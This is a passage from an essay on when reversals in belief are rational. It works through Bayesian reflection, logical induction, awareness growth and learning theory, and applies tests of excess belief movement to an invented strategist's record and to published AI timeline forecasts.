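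## Reversals that come from thinking rather than new evidence

A language model that reasons for twenty paragraphs receives no new facts, and neither does a strategist who thinks of an objection to her own plan. The martingale property, that today's credence equals the expected value of tomorrow's, is a theorem about people who receive evidence. Whether it also applies to someone who only thinks depends on what she gains from thinking.

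Suppose a supporter of a pause in AI development turns against it. She may have read a survey in which developers said they would move abroad, a result to which she had assigned some probability before the survey began. She may have combined two existing beliefs that she could have combined at any time, that a pause restrains only the companies that obey it and that the least careful companies would not obey. Or she may have realized, having never considered it before, that unused computer chips could pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends.

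### Evidence she had foreseen

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned the martingale property into a general demand on anyone who has opinions about her own future opinions. His reflection principle concerns a person who supposes that her later credence in a statement A will be r. On that supposition, her credence in A should be r now:

$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r) = r$$

Averaging over every value that r might take gives the martingale property.

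The main argument for the principle uses a diachronic Dutch book, which Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes as a series of bets, offered at different times and each acceptable when offered, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a strategist has a sign credence of 0.8 for a pause and sees a 70% chance that a book on her desk will lower it to 0.2. She does not let this affect her present view, and would still say 0.8 on the supposition that the book will change her mind. A bookmaker can then sell her two tickets at prices she considers fair:

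- For 0.80, she buys a ticket that pays 1 if a pause does more good than harm. She gets her money back if the book does not lower her credence to 0.2.
- For 0.42, she buys a ticket that pays 0.60 if the book does lower her credence to 0.2.

She loses 0.42 whether or not the book changes her mind. If it does, the bookmaker buys back the first ticket for 0.20, so she loses 0.60 on that ticket and gains 0.18 on the second. If it doesn't, she gets her 0.80 back on the first ticket and loses 0.42 on the second.

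Most philosophers nevertheless accept exceptions. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that his critics' examples mainly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. Ulysses should not adopt today the beliefs he expects to hold while listening. Forgetting is another exception. A person who has just eaten spaghetti can be certain of it, even though she knows that in a year she will not know what she ate tonight.

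These cases are awkward because a betting argument like the one for reflection also supports Bayes' rule, as Briggs points out in *Distorted Reflection*. If the argument for reflection wrongly condemns Ulysses, perhaps the argument for Bayes' rule should not be trusted either. Maher, in *Diachronic Rationality*, calls the argument for reflection fallacious, but adds that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of belief that violates the principle. *Diachronic Dutch Books* discusses a test that Briggs proposed for separating good betting arguments from bad ones. Briggs accepts reflection for a person who is certain that she will learn only truths and will update on them by Bayes' rule.

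These exceptions do little to justify excess movement. Ulysses is right to disregard his later opinion because it will be unreliable. When the diner's credence in spaghetti falls from 1 to 0.1, she has lost information, and the fall adds 0.9 to her excess movement. So when the evidence was foreseeable, persistent excess movement across many questions still points to a bias, such as overreaction, base-rate neglect or overconfident starting credences. A strategist who expects a book to persuade her too easily can decide before reading it how much she will let it change her view.

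### Consequences she had not worked out

A perfect Bayesian never changes her mind by thinking, because the laws of probability require her to know every logical consequence of her beliefs already. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how demanding this requirement is with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, so a Bayesian must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated the digit.

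Real people can treat their own thinking as an experiment. Suppose a strategist has a credence of 0.7 that her plan is good, and sets aside a week to look for a fatal flaw. She gives herself a 0.5 chance of finding one if the plan is bad, and a 0.1 chance of wrongly believing she has found one if it is good. Her overall chance of reporting a flaw is then 0.22. Reporting a flaw would lower her credence to 0.32, and finding none would raise it to 0.81. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.7, so the martingale property holds. It holds because she assigned probabilities to the week's possible results in advance.

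Garrabrant and colleagues worked out a general standard for such reasoners. They imagine a reasoner who assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process proves theorems one by one. As in Vovk's game, her probabilities are prices, in this case for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true.

A trader is a rule that determines what to buy and sell based on past prices. It exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. For example, if the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share every day. Once the proof appears, she has to pay out $1 on each share and loses 50 cents a day from then on.

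A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit her. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can be a logical inductor. Their program combines a growing collection of traders into one, and on day n it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. The combined trader's total profit therefore stays below $1.

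A logical inductor's probability for any fixed statement must eventually settle. If it kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The inductor also obeys a version of the martingale property. Over a long sequence of statements that an efficient program can list, the gap between its present probability and its own estimate of its future probability shrinks to zero, so it learns not to believe statements that it expects to doubt after more thought.

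However, these guarantees apply only in the long run. Suppose a credence swings between 0.2 and 0.8 a thousand times and then settles. A trader who bought at every low and sold at every high would earn $600. That sum is finite, so the swings do not break the rule. No finite record can break it, because a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its probabilities are changed on a finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how fast the beliefs converge are poor. An observer therefore cannot use the theory to decide how many reversals to allow a strategist in her first ten years.

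The theory also does not require a strategist to know anything that is hard to compute, such as a subtle consequence of her beliefs, but she should learn simple patterns in her own changes of mind. If her first impression of a policy is usually too favourable, then after forty policies she should start lower on the forty-first. Vovk's Sceptic uses a very simple rule, betting that credences will return toward one half. If he keeps winning against her across a long run of similar questions, she has not learned how unreliable her first thoughts are.

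A few large reversals on one question are much weaker evidence, because they may show only that she announced a number before she had finished thinking. Two people with the same beliefs and conclusion will have different excess movement if only one publishes every intermediate step.

### When a failed search is hard to interpret

The MIT philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that a rational person can expect thinking to move her in a particular direction. He once had a book by Steven Pinker and one by Thomas Piketty on his shelf, and he could easily predict that Pinker's would make him more optimistic about the economic system and Piketty's less so.

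Dorst's central example is a word puzzle. Haley wonders whether a fair coin landed heads. If it did, she sees a string of letters and blanks that can be filled in to make an English word, such as P_A_ET ("planet"). If it landed tails, she sees a string that can't, such as P_G_ER. She has seven seconds to look, and when there is a word, she misses it half the time. The table gives her credence in heads after the search, first by Bayes' rule and then by Dorst's account.

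| What happens | Probability | Bayes' rule | Dorst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word exists | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A word exists and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| A word exists and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

The two accounts differ when she misses a word. Dorst thinks a string containing a word she missed looks "word-like", and that she should respond to this even though she cannot be certain she has noticed it. A found word is easy to interpret, but he considers a failed search ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure what it is rational to think. Her rational credence therefore rises on average from 0.5 to about 0.58, and she can know this in advance.

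If Dorst is right, a deliberation ladder could be rational. Finding a flaw in a plan is clear evidence, like finding a word, but failing to find one is ambiguous evidence. With the same numbers, a search for flaws would on average lower a strategist's sign credence from 0.5 to about 0.42, and a search for replies to those flaws would tend to raise it again.

Defenders of the standard rule reply that the example never specifies what Haley observes. In Dorst's model, a string is word-like exactly when a word exists, so she could not tell that a string is word-like without knowing the answer. If she instead gets a hunch that is right two thirds of the time whenever she finds nothing, Bayes' rule puts her credence in heads at 1/2 when the hunch favours a word and 1/5 when it does not. The probabilities of these outcomes are 1/3 and 5/12, and the probability of finding a word is 1/4. Her average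 credence is then 1/3 × 1/2 + 5/12 × 1/5 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the predictable rise disappears.

Dorst objects that a person cannot always identify her evidence with certainty, and that insisting she can rules out ambiguity. This is a fair description of people, but his model also relies on a strong assumption, that Haley cannot tell what her own rational credence is. That credence is 2/3 only when a word exists, so if she knew it was 2/3, she would know there was a word. A strategist who records and reviews her credences is not in quite that position. She can also learn from past searches how often failing to find a flaw meant there was none, which gives her a likelihood ratio for the next failure.

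The movement test would not detect Haley's drift. Her search begins at exactly 0.5, so her average movement and average uncertainty reduction are equal, at 1/12 each. A test of whether credences rise or fall on average would be better at detecting drift, especially if it separated searches for objections from searches for support.

### Possibilities that were not on the list

The martingale property gives no guidance on awareness growth, so economists and philosophers have looked for a separate rule. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes a case in which people discover a link between an action and a consequence that they had not thought possible. French doctors working on the Panama Canal stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

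Karni and Vierø's rule for such discoveries takes probability from the old possibilities in proportion to their size and gives it to the new one. If A and B are two old possibilities that exclude each other, and P⁺ is the credence after the discovery, then

$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

They call this "reverse Bayesianism" because ordinary updating rules possibilities out and shares their probability among the rest in the same proportional way.

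Suppose a strategist gives 0.6 to the possibility that nanotechnology funding keeps responsible developers ahead and 0.4 to the possibility that it leads to terrible weapons. She then thinks of a third possibility, that superintelligence would have arrived first and removed the danger, and gives it 0.5. The first two shrink to 0.3 and 0.2, still in a ratio of 3 to 2. If funding does harm in the third case, her sign credence falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The rule limits how the old possibilities change relative to each other, but not how much probability the new one receives, so it permits a sign flip of almost any size.

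In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratios need not stay fixed. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. Because this new possibility explains what you saw, an affair now seems less likely, relative to a warm friendship, than it did before. Similarly, in AI strategy, a company's silence about its safety research may look like neglect until someone suggests that it is keeping the results secret for security reasons.

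In another of their examples, a filmgoer is unsure whether her cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that films also differ in how difficult their language is. She thinks the cinema's owner prefers simple films, and she associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. The ratio between the probabilities of her old possibilities has changed, although she has only divided them more finely and has not added a new rival.

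The philosopher Anna Mahtani found a case in which the rule conflicts with itself. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then you realize that there may be another tenant. The rule requires "the landlord is singing" to remain as likely as "Bob is singing" and also as likely as "a tenant is singing". Both can hold only if this other tenant has no chance of being the singer.

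Supporters of the rule could say that awareness grows first, with the ratios fixed, and that ordinary learning then changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, since nothing that would count as learning happens between the two stages. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes two different stages, in which a person first works out how her set of possibilities has changed and only then extends her credences to the new set. He argues that Mahtani's cases show why a theory of the first stage must come before any rule for the second.

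Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be reasonable in restricted settings, such as when a scientist adds a new theory to a list of mutually exclusive rivals. New considerations about AI strategy are rarely like this, because they usually change how the older ones relate to each other. So there is no accepted rule for how far the strategist should have moved. Her fall from 0.6 to 0.3 adds 0.06 to her excess movement. It shows that her set of possibilities was incomplete, but not that she handled the new one badly.

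### Replacing the whole model

A person can also decide that her picture of the world is wrong without knowing beforehand what would replace it. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, starts with someone who is certain that a coin is fair. Even after a hundred heads in a row, under Bayes' rule she still gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads. She could begin with a wider range of beliefs about how biased the coin is, but if the tosses alternated between heads and tails, she would become ever more confident that they were random and fair. Listing every pattern in advance is impractical, and Weinstein compares it to making a chess player decide on her entire strategy before the first move.

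He calls a change that departs from Bayes' rule a paradigm shift, and measures its cost by the sure loss that a bookmaker could impose. If α is the probability she initially gives to ever having a paradigm shift, then

$$\text{sure loss} \le \alpha \times \text{the most she could win or lose on bets made after a shift}$$

If someone thinks she has a 5% chance of ever switching models and never risks more than $100 after she switches, nobody can guarantee that she loses more than $5. So she can be nearly as consistent as a Bayesian and still abandon a bad model.

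The 5% has to cover every shift she might make. Any particular sequence of a hundred tosses is extremely improbable, so someone who finds a reason for a new theory in whatever she sees is certain to shift. Her α is then 1, and the limit does not protect her. Weinstein's remedy is to plan shifts a little ahead. When she begins to suspect a pattern, she names future observations that are unlikely under her current beliefs and would make her abandon her model. If the probabilities of all her planned shifts never add up to more than 5%, her overall chance of shifting is at most 5%.

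This allows a strategist a rare change of outlook, but not a new one every few months. A single step can add at most 1 to excess movement, so if she initially gives one shift a 5% chance, it adds at most 0.05 to the excess movement she should expect. If she gave paradigm shifts a small probability and has announced four in two years, she was either poorly calibrated or very unlucky.

### Questions that require reversals

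Even an ideal inquirer must change her answer to some questions. In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold independently studied procedures that may revise their answers. Such a procedure succeeds if it changes its answer finitely many times and its last answer is correct. It doesn't have to signal which answer is its last. The philosopher Kevin Kelly later built a theory of scientific method on this idea, in which a good method avoids unnecessary reversals.

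Suppose a sealed machine will release at most two marbles, at unpredictable times, and the question is whether the total will be odd or even. A method that is sure to end with the right answer must eventually settle on "even" if no marble appears, since zero is even. If a marble comes out after that, the method must eventually switch to "odd", because there may never be another. If a second comes out, it must switch back. Any such method can therefore be forced to reverse twice. With at most ten marbles it can be forced to reverse ten times, and with no limit on marbles, the number of reversals is also unlimited.

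A deliberation ladder has the same structure if every new consideration overturns the verdict and nobody knows how many remain. The right verdict then depends on whether the total number of considerations is odd or even, and a strategist who always gives the verdict of the arguments found so far will reverse with each new one. Under the theory, only the reversals she could have avoided would count against her. In the marble case, saying "odd" before any marble has appeared risks an avoidable reversal, because the machine can release nothing until she returns to "even" and then force the usual two reversals.

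These results concern the worst case, while the martingale property concerns the average. Suppose a Bayesian watches the machine until her credence in "odd" has fallen to 0.05. A marble appears, and after another long wait her credence reaches 0.95. Then the second marble takes it to 0. She has made two large reversals without an error. But by the limits on large moves, the first had at most a 1 in 19 chance and the second at most a 1 in 20 chance, so she would have given the pair a probability of at most 1 in 380. Learning theory shows that someone can produce such a record without error, but not that this is likely. Like logical induction, it also has the weakness of counting a method as successful even if it reaches the right answer long after anyone needed it.

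### Whether past surprises should have prepared her

If unexpected considerations have overturned someone's view several times, she should arguably have allowed for another. Awareness growth is the most tempting excuse for her reversals, since she broke no rule by failing to imagine something. But she already had a credence in "a pause does more good than harm" before she thought of the stockpile of chips, and that credence was supposed to cover every way a pause could turn out.

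Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, support part of this objection. They argue that a person can predict that her awareness will grow, but not what she will become aware of. She can represent the unknown by a "subjective catch-all", a vague possibility such as "something I have not thought of". Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour it under every outcome she can describe and still reject it because she gives enough weight to harms she cannot describe. They also give a betting argument for extending the reflection principle to awareness growth that a person anticipates.

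The effect on a ladder can be large. Suppose the arguments a strategist knows would, taken alone, justify a sign credence of 0.8. She thinks there is a probability q that another consideration will turn up and reverse the balance to 0.2, after which the same thing may happen again in the other direction. If nothing more turns up, 0.8 stands. Let x be the credence she should hold now. By symmetry, she should hold 1 − x after a reversal, so the martingale property requires

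$$x = q(1-x) + 0.8(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{0.8 + 0.2q}{1+q}$$

She could estimate q with Laplace's rule of succession, which assigns probability (s + 1)/(s + 2) to another reversal after s reversals in a row. In the table, q is fixed from that point on.

| Reversals so far | Chance of another (q) | Credence she should hold | Size of the next swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
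| 1 | 2/3 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 7/8 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

A reasoner may still change her verdict at every step of the argument, as a method in learning theory must, but her credence should hardly move. Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder contains six changes of advice, so someone who had worked through it would have good reason to keep her credence close to one half.

The calculation depends on a fair count of past surprises. A strategist who remembers the six arguments that changed her mind and forgets thirty that did not will overestimate q. Even a fair count may be a poor guide to future surprises. Bostrom suggests, as one possible cause of the ladders, that thinkers have only recently found the right concepts. If so, large surprises may eventually run out. A surprise in one field, such as the economics of computer chips, may also be weak evidence of how many remain in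 another, such as the politics of a treaty.

These difficulties leave her free to choose among many values of q, but hardly any would justify repeated swings between 0.8 and 0.2. Even if she thinks another reversal has only a one in four chance, her probability should be 0.68. The objection is therefore weak against someone who meets her first or second surprise, but strong against someone who has met six and still goes to 0.8 or 0.2 each time. Six such swings are enough to fail the single-stream movement test. By then, new possibilities may explain why her verdict changed, but her confidence after each change is a bias she had every opportunity to notice.

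## Testing a record of AI strategy views

An invented example shows what the tests can do with one person's judgments. Every two months for a year, a strategist writes down her sign credence for a pause in AI development:

$$0.60,\quad 0.35,\quad 0.65,\quad 0.40,\quad 0.70,\quad 0.45,\quad 0.60$$

Her verdict flips six times, and she ends the year exactly as unsure as she began it.

### What a single record can prove

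The squared changes are 0.0625, 0.09, 0.0625, 0.09, 0.0625 and 0.0225, so her movement is 0.39. Her uncertainty is 0.24 at both the start and the end, so her uncertainty reduction is zero and all of her movement is excess. A Bayesian who starts at 0.60 should expect movement of at most 0.24, but by Markov's inequality the probability of reaching 0.39 could be as high as 0.24/0.39, or 0.62. The movement test therefore does not reject the hypothesis that she updated as a Bayesian.

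Movement totals of this size are common. If one announcement settled the question, a Bayesian at 0.60 would have a 40% chance of dropping straight to 0, which would add 0.36 to her total. The strategist's record is odd because she moved this far and is still at 0.60. Vovk's Sceptic takes this into account by betting that credences will return toward one half. With the stakes used earlier, his capital would grow from 1 to 3.9 over the strategist's six changes, and his chance of ever reaching 3.9 against a Bayesian is at most 26%.

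Counting the large swings gives a stricter limit. Her first five changes are all at least 0.25 and alternate in direction. For an odd number of swings n = 2k + 1, each of size at least a and starting with a rise, Davis finds that the midpoint most favourable to a Bayesian is

$$m = k+1-\sqrt{k^2+k+\tfrac{a^2}{4}}$$

With five swings of 0.25, m is about 0.547, and the maximum chance is

$$\left(\frac{0.422}{0.672}\right)^{3}\times\left(\frac{0.328}{0.578}\right)^{2}\approx 0.08$$

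A record that starts with a fall, like hers, has the same limit. If the observer would have counted a record that started with either a rise or a fall, the limit doubles to 0.16. Both limits are above the usual 5% threshold.

The result also depends heavily on the size of swing the observer decides to count:

| Minimum swing | Swings in her record | Highest chance for a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 | 0.16 |
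| 0.20 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 1 |

An observer has to pick the size before he sees the numbers. If he tried several sizes and reported the best one, he would be choosing 0.25 because it fits this record.

He should also avoid the Z test here, because its bell-curve approximation is too unreliable with so little data. Her six changes give Z = 5.7, which would be overwhelming evidence if the approximation held. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 for the test, and it would take about eight records like hers to reach that.

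### How to keep a record worth testing

The strategist should start by writing down one statement and keeping its wording fixed, such as "A one-year halt to the largest training runs, starting in 2027, would lower the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with no halt." This specifies the policy, the alternative, the outcome and the period, whereas "A pause would be good" is too vague. If her judgment depends on rare outcomes, she also needs their probabilities and values, because the expected value can change sign while the sign credence barely changes.

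She then records her credence on dates she has fixed in advance, whether or not it has changed. Between those dates she logs every argument she meets, including those that don't change her mind. Each entry should give the argument's direction, where she found it, and her estimate of its strength as a likelihood ratio. She should write the ratio down before she revises her credence, so that she can later compare it with the revision. A fall in credence from 0.60 to 0.35 takes the odds from 1.5 to 0.54, which treats the argument as 2.8 times as probable if a pause is harmful as if it is not. If she logged a ratio of 1.3, she overreacted or forgot to log something.

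A strategist can also turn some arguments into forecasting questions that will resolve soon. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of a long-running expert panel on AI, the organisers say they asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey. For the argument that a pause would drive developers abroad, a strategist could forecast how many developers will announce a move.

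To estimate noise, she should answer the same question again a few days later, before she has learned anything new. If her errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, they add about 0.03 to her movement over six changes. They would need a standard deviation of 0.18 to produce all 0.39. Even people who follow the subject closely are likely to make some errors. For example, a commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) placed his forecasts between those of two other forecasters, then looked at his numbers again, withdrew the comparison and said his views were not very stable on reflection.

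Finally, an observer pools the records of independent people, or one person's records on unrelated questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise reporting average excess movement, the normalised figure and Z together. They also mention a cruder limit that doesn't rely on the bell curve. If S is the total excess movement, then

$$\text{chance of a total at least as far from zero as } S \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(\frac{-2S^2}{\sum(2p-1)^2}\right)$$

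where the sum runs over the credence at the start of every change. For the strategist's record alone this gives 0.99, which is useless. For eight independent records just like it, the limit is 0.007. Real records would vary, and a fair sample of Bayesians would include many with negative excess movement.

### How a record can mislead

A record can show a false reversal if the question changes between entries. Suppose the strategist's first two entries concern a pause by American companies, and the third concerns a pause under an international treaty. The rise from 0.35 to 0.65 may then reflect compatible opinions about two policies. The observer should split the record between the second and third entries, which lowers the strategist's movement from 0.39 to 0.30.

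Most questions about strategy never resolve, because nobody can see what would have happened under the other policy, so the observer has no final 0 or 1 to add. In this case, her total excess movement would be positive under either outcome, at 0.31 if a pause turned out to do good and 0.51 if it turned out to do harm. The observer could instead ask about a future verdict, such as whether most members of a named panel will agree in 2035 that the pause helped. That question will resolve, but the test then concerns her beliefs about the panel.

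When strategists respond to the same news, their records are not independent and together count as roughly one record. If eight strategists all turn against a pause after reading the same report, the limit of 0.007 no longer applies.

People also notice a record because its judgments reversed. If an observer looks through the records of twenty Bayesians, each with an 8% chance of making five large swings, he has about an 81% chance of finding at least one such record. If he publishes only that one, readers will think the chance of finding it was 8%. He should choose whose records to test before reading them, and report all of them.

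### Timeline forecasts by named people

No published study appears to have applied the movement test to anyone's credence that an AI policy does more good than harm. The closest public records are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. These forecasts matter for strategy because a pause that looks urgent to someone who expects superhuman researchers next year may look premature to someone who expects them in 2050.

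The best documented records come from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in recent years has meant AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row comes from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which both men moved their medians about a year and a half earlier.

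| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | none recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Turn of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both men moved their forecasts earlier for years, then later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that such AI will arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

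Squaring these changes in years and adding them up would give a meaningless total, because no amount of movement in a date is suspicious without some measure of how uncertain the forecaster was. The same is true of expected values. Medians have a further problem, because they need not form a martingale. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year until it comes. Her median is always about 6.6 years away, so she can be 90% sure, without making any mistake, that a year from now her median date will be a year later.

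The AI Futures Project's forecasters were asked whether a year of new data would make them less uncertain about when coding will be automated. They replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that their uncertainty could easily rise. For example, if progress looked slower than expected, they would spread their probability over more distant years.

Credences that an event will happen by a fixed date form a belief stream, and the record contains a few examples. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and by early 2020 he gave 40%. In 2021 Lifland roughly agreed with a published estimate of more than 10% for transformative AI by 2036. He put the probability at about 20% in July 2022, and his mid-2024 median of 2035 implies about 50%. Joe Carlsmith gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 in his 2021 report, and raised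 this to more than 10% in a note he added in May 2022.

| Forecaster and statement | Credences | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, human-level AI by 2040 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Lifland, transformative AI by 2036 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.16 | 0.26 |
| Carlsmith, AI catastrophe by 2070 | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.0025 | −0.0425 | 0.045 |

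All three records show excess movement, because each began with a low credence and moved toward one half. None is surprising on its own. A Bayesian's credence has up to a 1 in 5 chance of ever rising from 0.10 to 0.50, and up to a 1 in 2 chance of rising from 0.05 to 0.10. The movement in the three records totals about 0.11, far below 3. The records are also not independent, because everyone saw AI progress faster than most people had predicted. Lifland's row also combines two definitions, transformative AI and AGI.

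The record since 2025 would be much more informative if it were complete. In January 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2027, so his credence in AGI before 2028 was above one half. A year later it must have been well below one half. If it fell from 0.55 to 0.20 and was back at 0.50 by November 2026, his movement was about 0.21. The 0.20 and 0.50 are guesses, but they give a total slightly below the 0.25 that a Bayesian starting at 0.55 should expect by the time she learns the answer. His revisions are compatible with good reasoning, although newspapers treated them as embarrassing.

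Later updates contain several of the distortions that would complicate a formal test. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced that its forecasts would now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters had previously been unclear about this, and some had already been assuming it even though the project's supporting material implied the opposite. A forecaster who had allowed for government restrictions would now give an earlier date without having changed their mind. The same update also replaced a single method of predicting automated coding with a weighted mixture of three.

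The timing of publication also depended on the news. The group planned quarterly updates but published the November one early, less than three months after the last, because it considered the subject urgent. The largest single influence was a report by the evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI itself. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. All the authors revised their views in response, so counting their revisions separately would count one surprise several times.

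If METR is right, a surprise of that size calls for a large update. But METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecasters may have given one uncertain estimate too much weight. We can't tell from the medians, but it would be easier to tell if each update gave probabilities for the same few dates. Brendan Halstead came close to this in August, when he gave a 60% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

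The project does better at recording its reasons. The April update lists four, including new test results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kokotajlo's lower estimate of the ability that automated coding requires, which he made because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. Readers can then ask whether Opus 4.6's success was counted twice. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared their scenario's measurable predictions with what happened (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised that figure to 75%.

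A forecaster's median can hide the fact that the same evidence moves two probabilities in opposite directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, but described a reasonable case that the same year's evidence should raise the probability for 2033, because the trend had become more reliable. A later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, moved toward faster progress and identified a specific mistake, which helps to distinguish a correction from a change in mood. Its author had expected AI to handle software tasks about 4 times as long when the results were easy to check, but the true factor seemed to be about 20.

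### Crowds and panels

Metaculus has long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, last updated in June 2026, collects medians from Metaculus and the prediction site Manifold, and warns readers not to treat specific months or years as definitive. It gives these dates without their history, so readers can't compute belief movement from them.

Comparing one question with another doesn't help much. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* discusses questions about weaker and stronger forms of AGI whose medians did not seem to fit together. Commenters suggested that the definitions differed, that different people had answered, and that some had forgotten to update their forecasts. One pointed out that the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians. The yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, which Grilo analysed, suit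 the movement test better.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, runs monthly surveys of the panel announced in *Introducing LEAP*, made up of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it repeated an old question for the first time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also from the institute, compares the answers of 264 people who had also taken part in summer 2025. Respondents divided probability among levels of a scale that measures how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

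The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual changes were much larger but partly cancelled out in these averages. In nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The average squared change must therefore exceed 0.26, even if no one else changed their forecast.

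For Bayesians, that figure should match the average fall in variance. The institute's summary does not give individual variances, but the experts' average answer in 2026 put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. If most of the rest was on levels 6 and 7, the variance of that distribution is roughly 1 to 1.5, part of which is disagreement between experts. So the panel's beliefs may have made a fifth of their expected movement in about a twentieth of the time to 2040. This could be due to overreaction, a year of unusually informative news, or the difficulty of dividing probability among many levels the same way twice. Retesting the experts after a week would help to distinguish these explanations.

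The same survey asked for the chance that most panelists will agree by 2100 that AGI exists, and when they will agree if they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median date of 2050. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 gives a credence of roughly 0.4 that they will agree by 2050. Repeating the questions over time would produce a series of credences that could be tested for excess movement.

In spring 2026 the panel was also asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected it to be positive. This comes close to a question about sign, but it concerns AI itself rather than an intervention, and only one survey has included it so far. Forecasts of catastrophe also come from a single survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's probability that an AI-related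 catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

### How often an estimate of AI risk should move

People who follow AI news sometimes worry that their probability of catastrophe changes every week. Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that people should expect frequent small changes. His example is the simple random walk described earlier, which takes an average of 2,500 one-point steps to get from 50% to either 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, that would mean four or five changes a week. Starting from 20% or 80%, the average is 1,600 steps.

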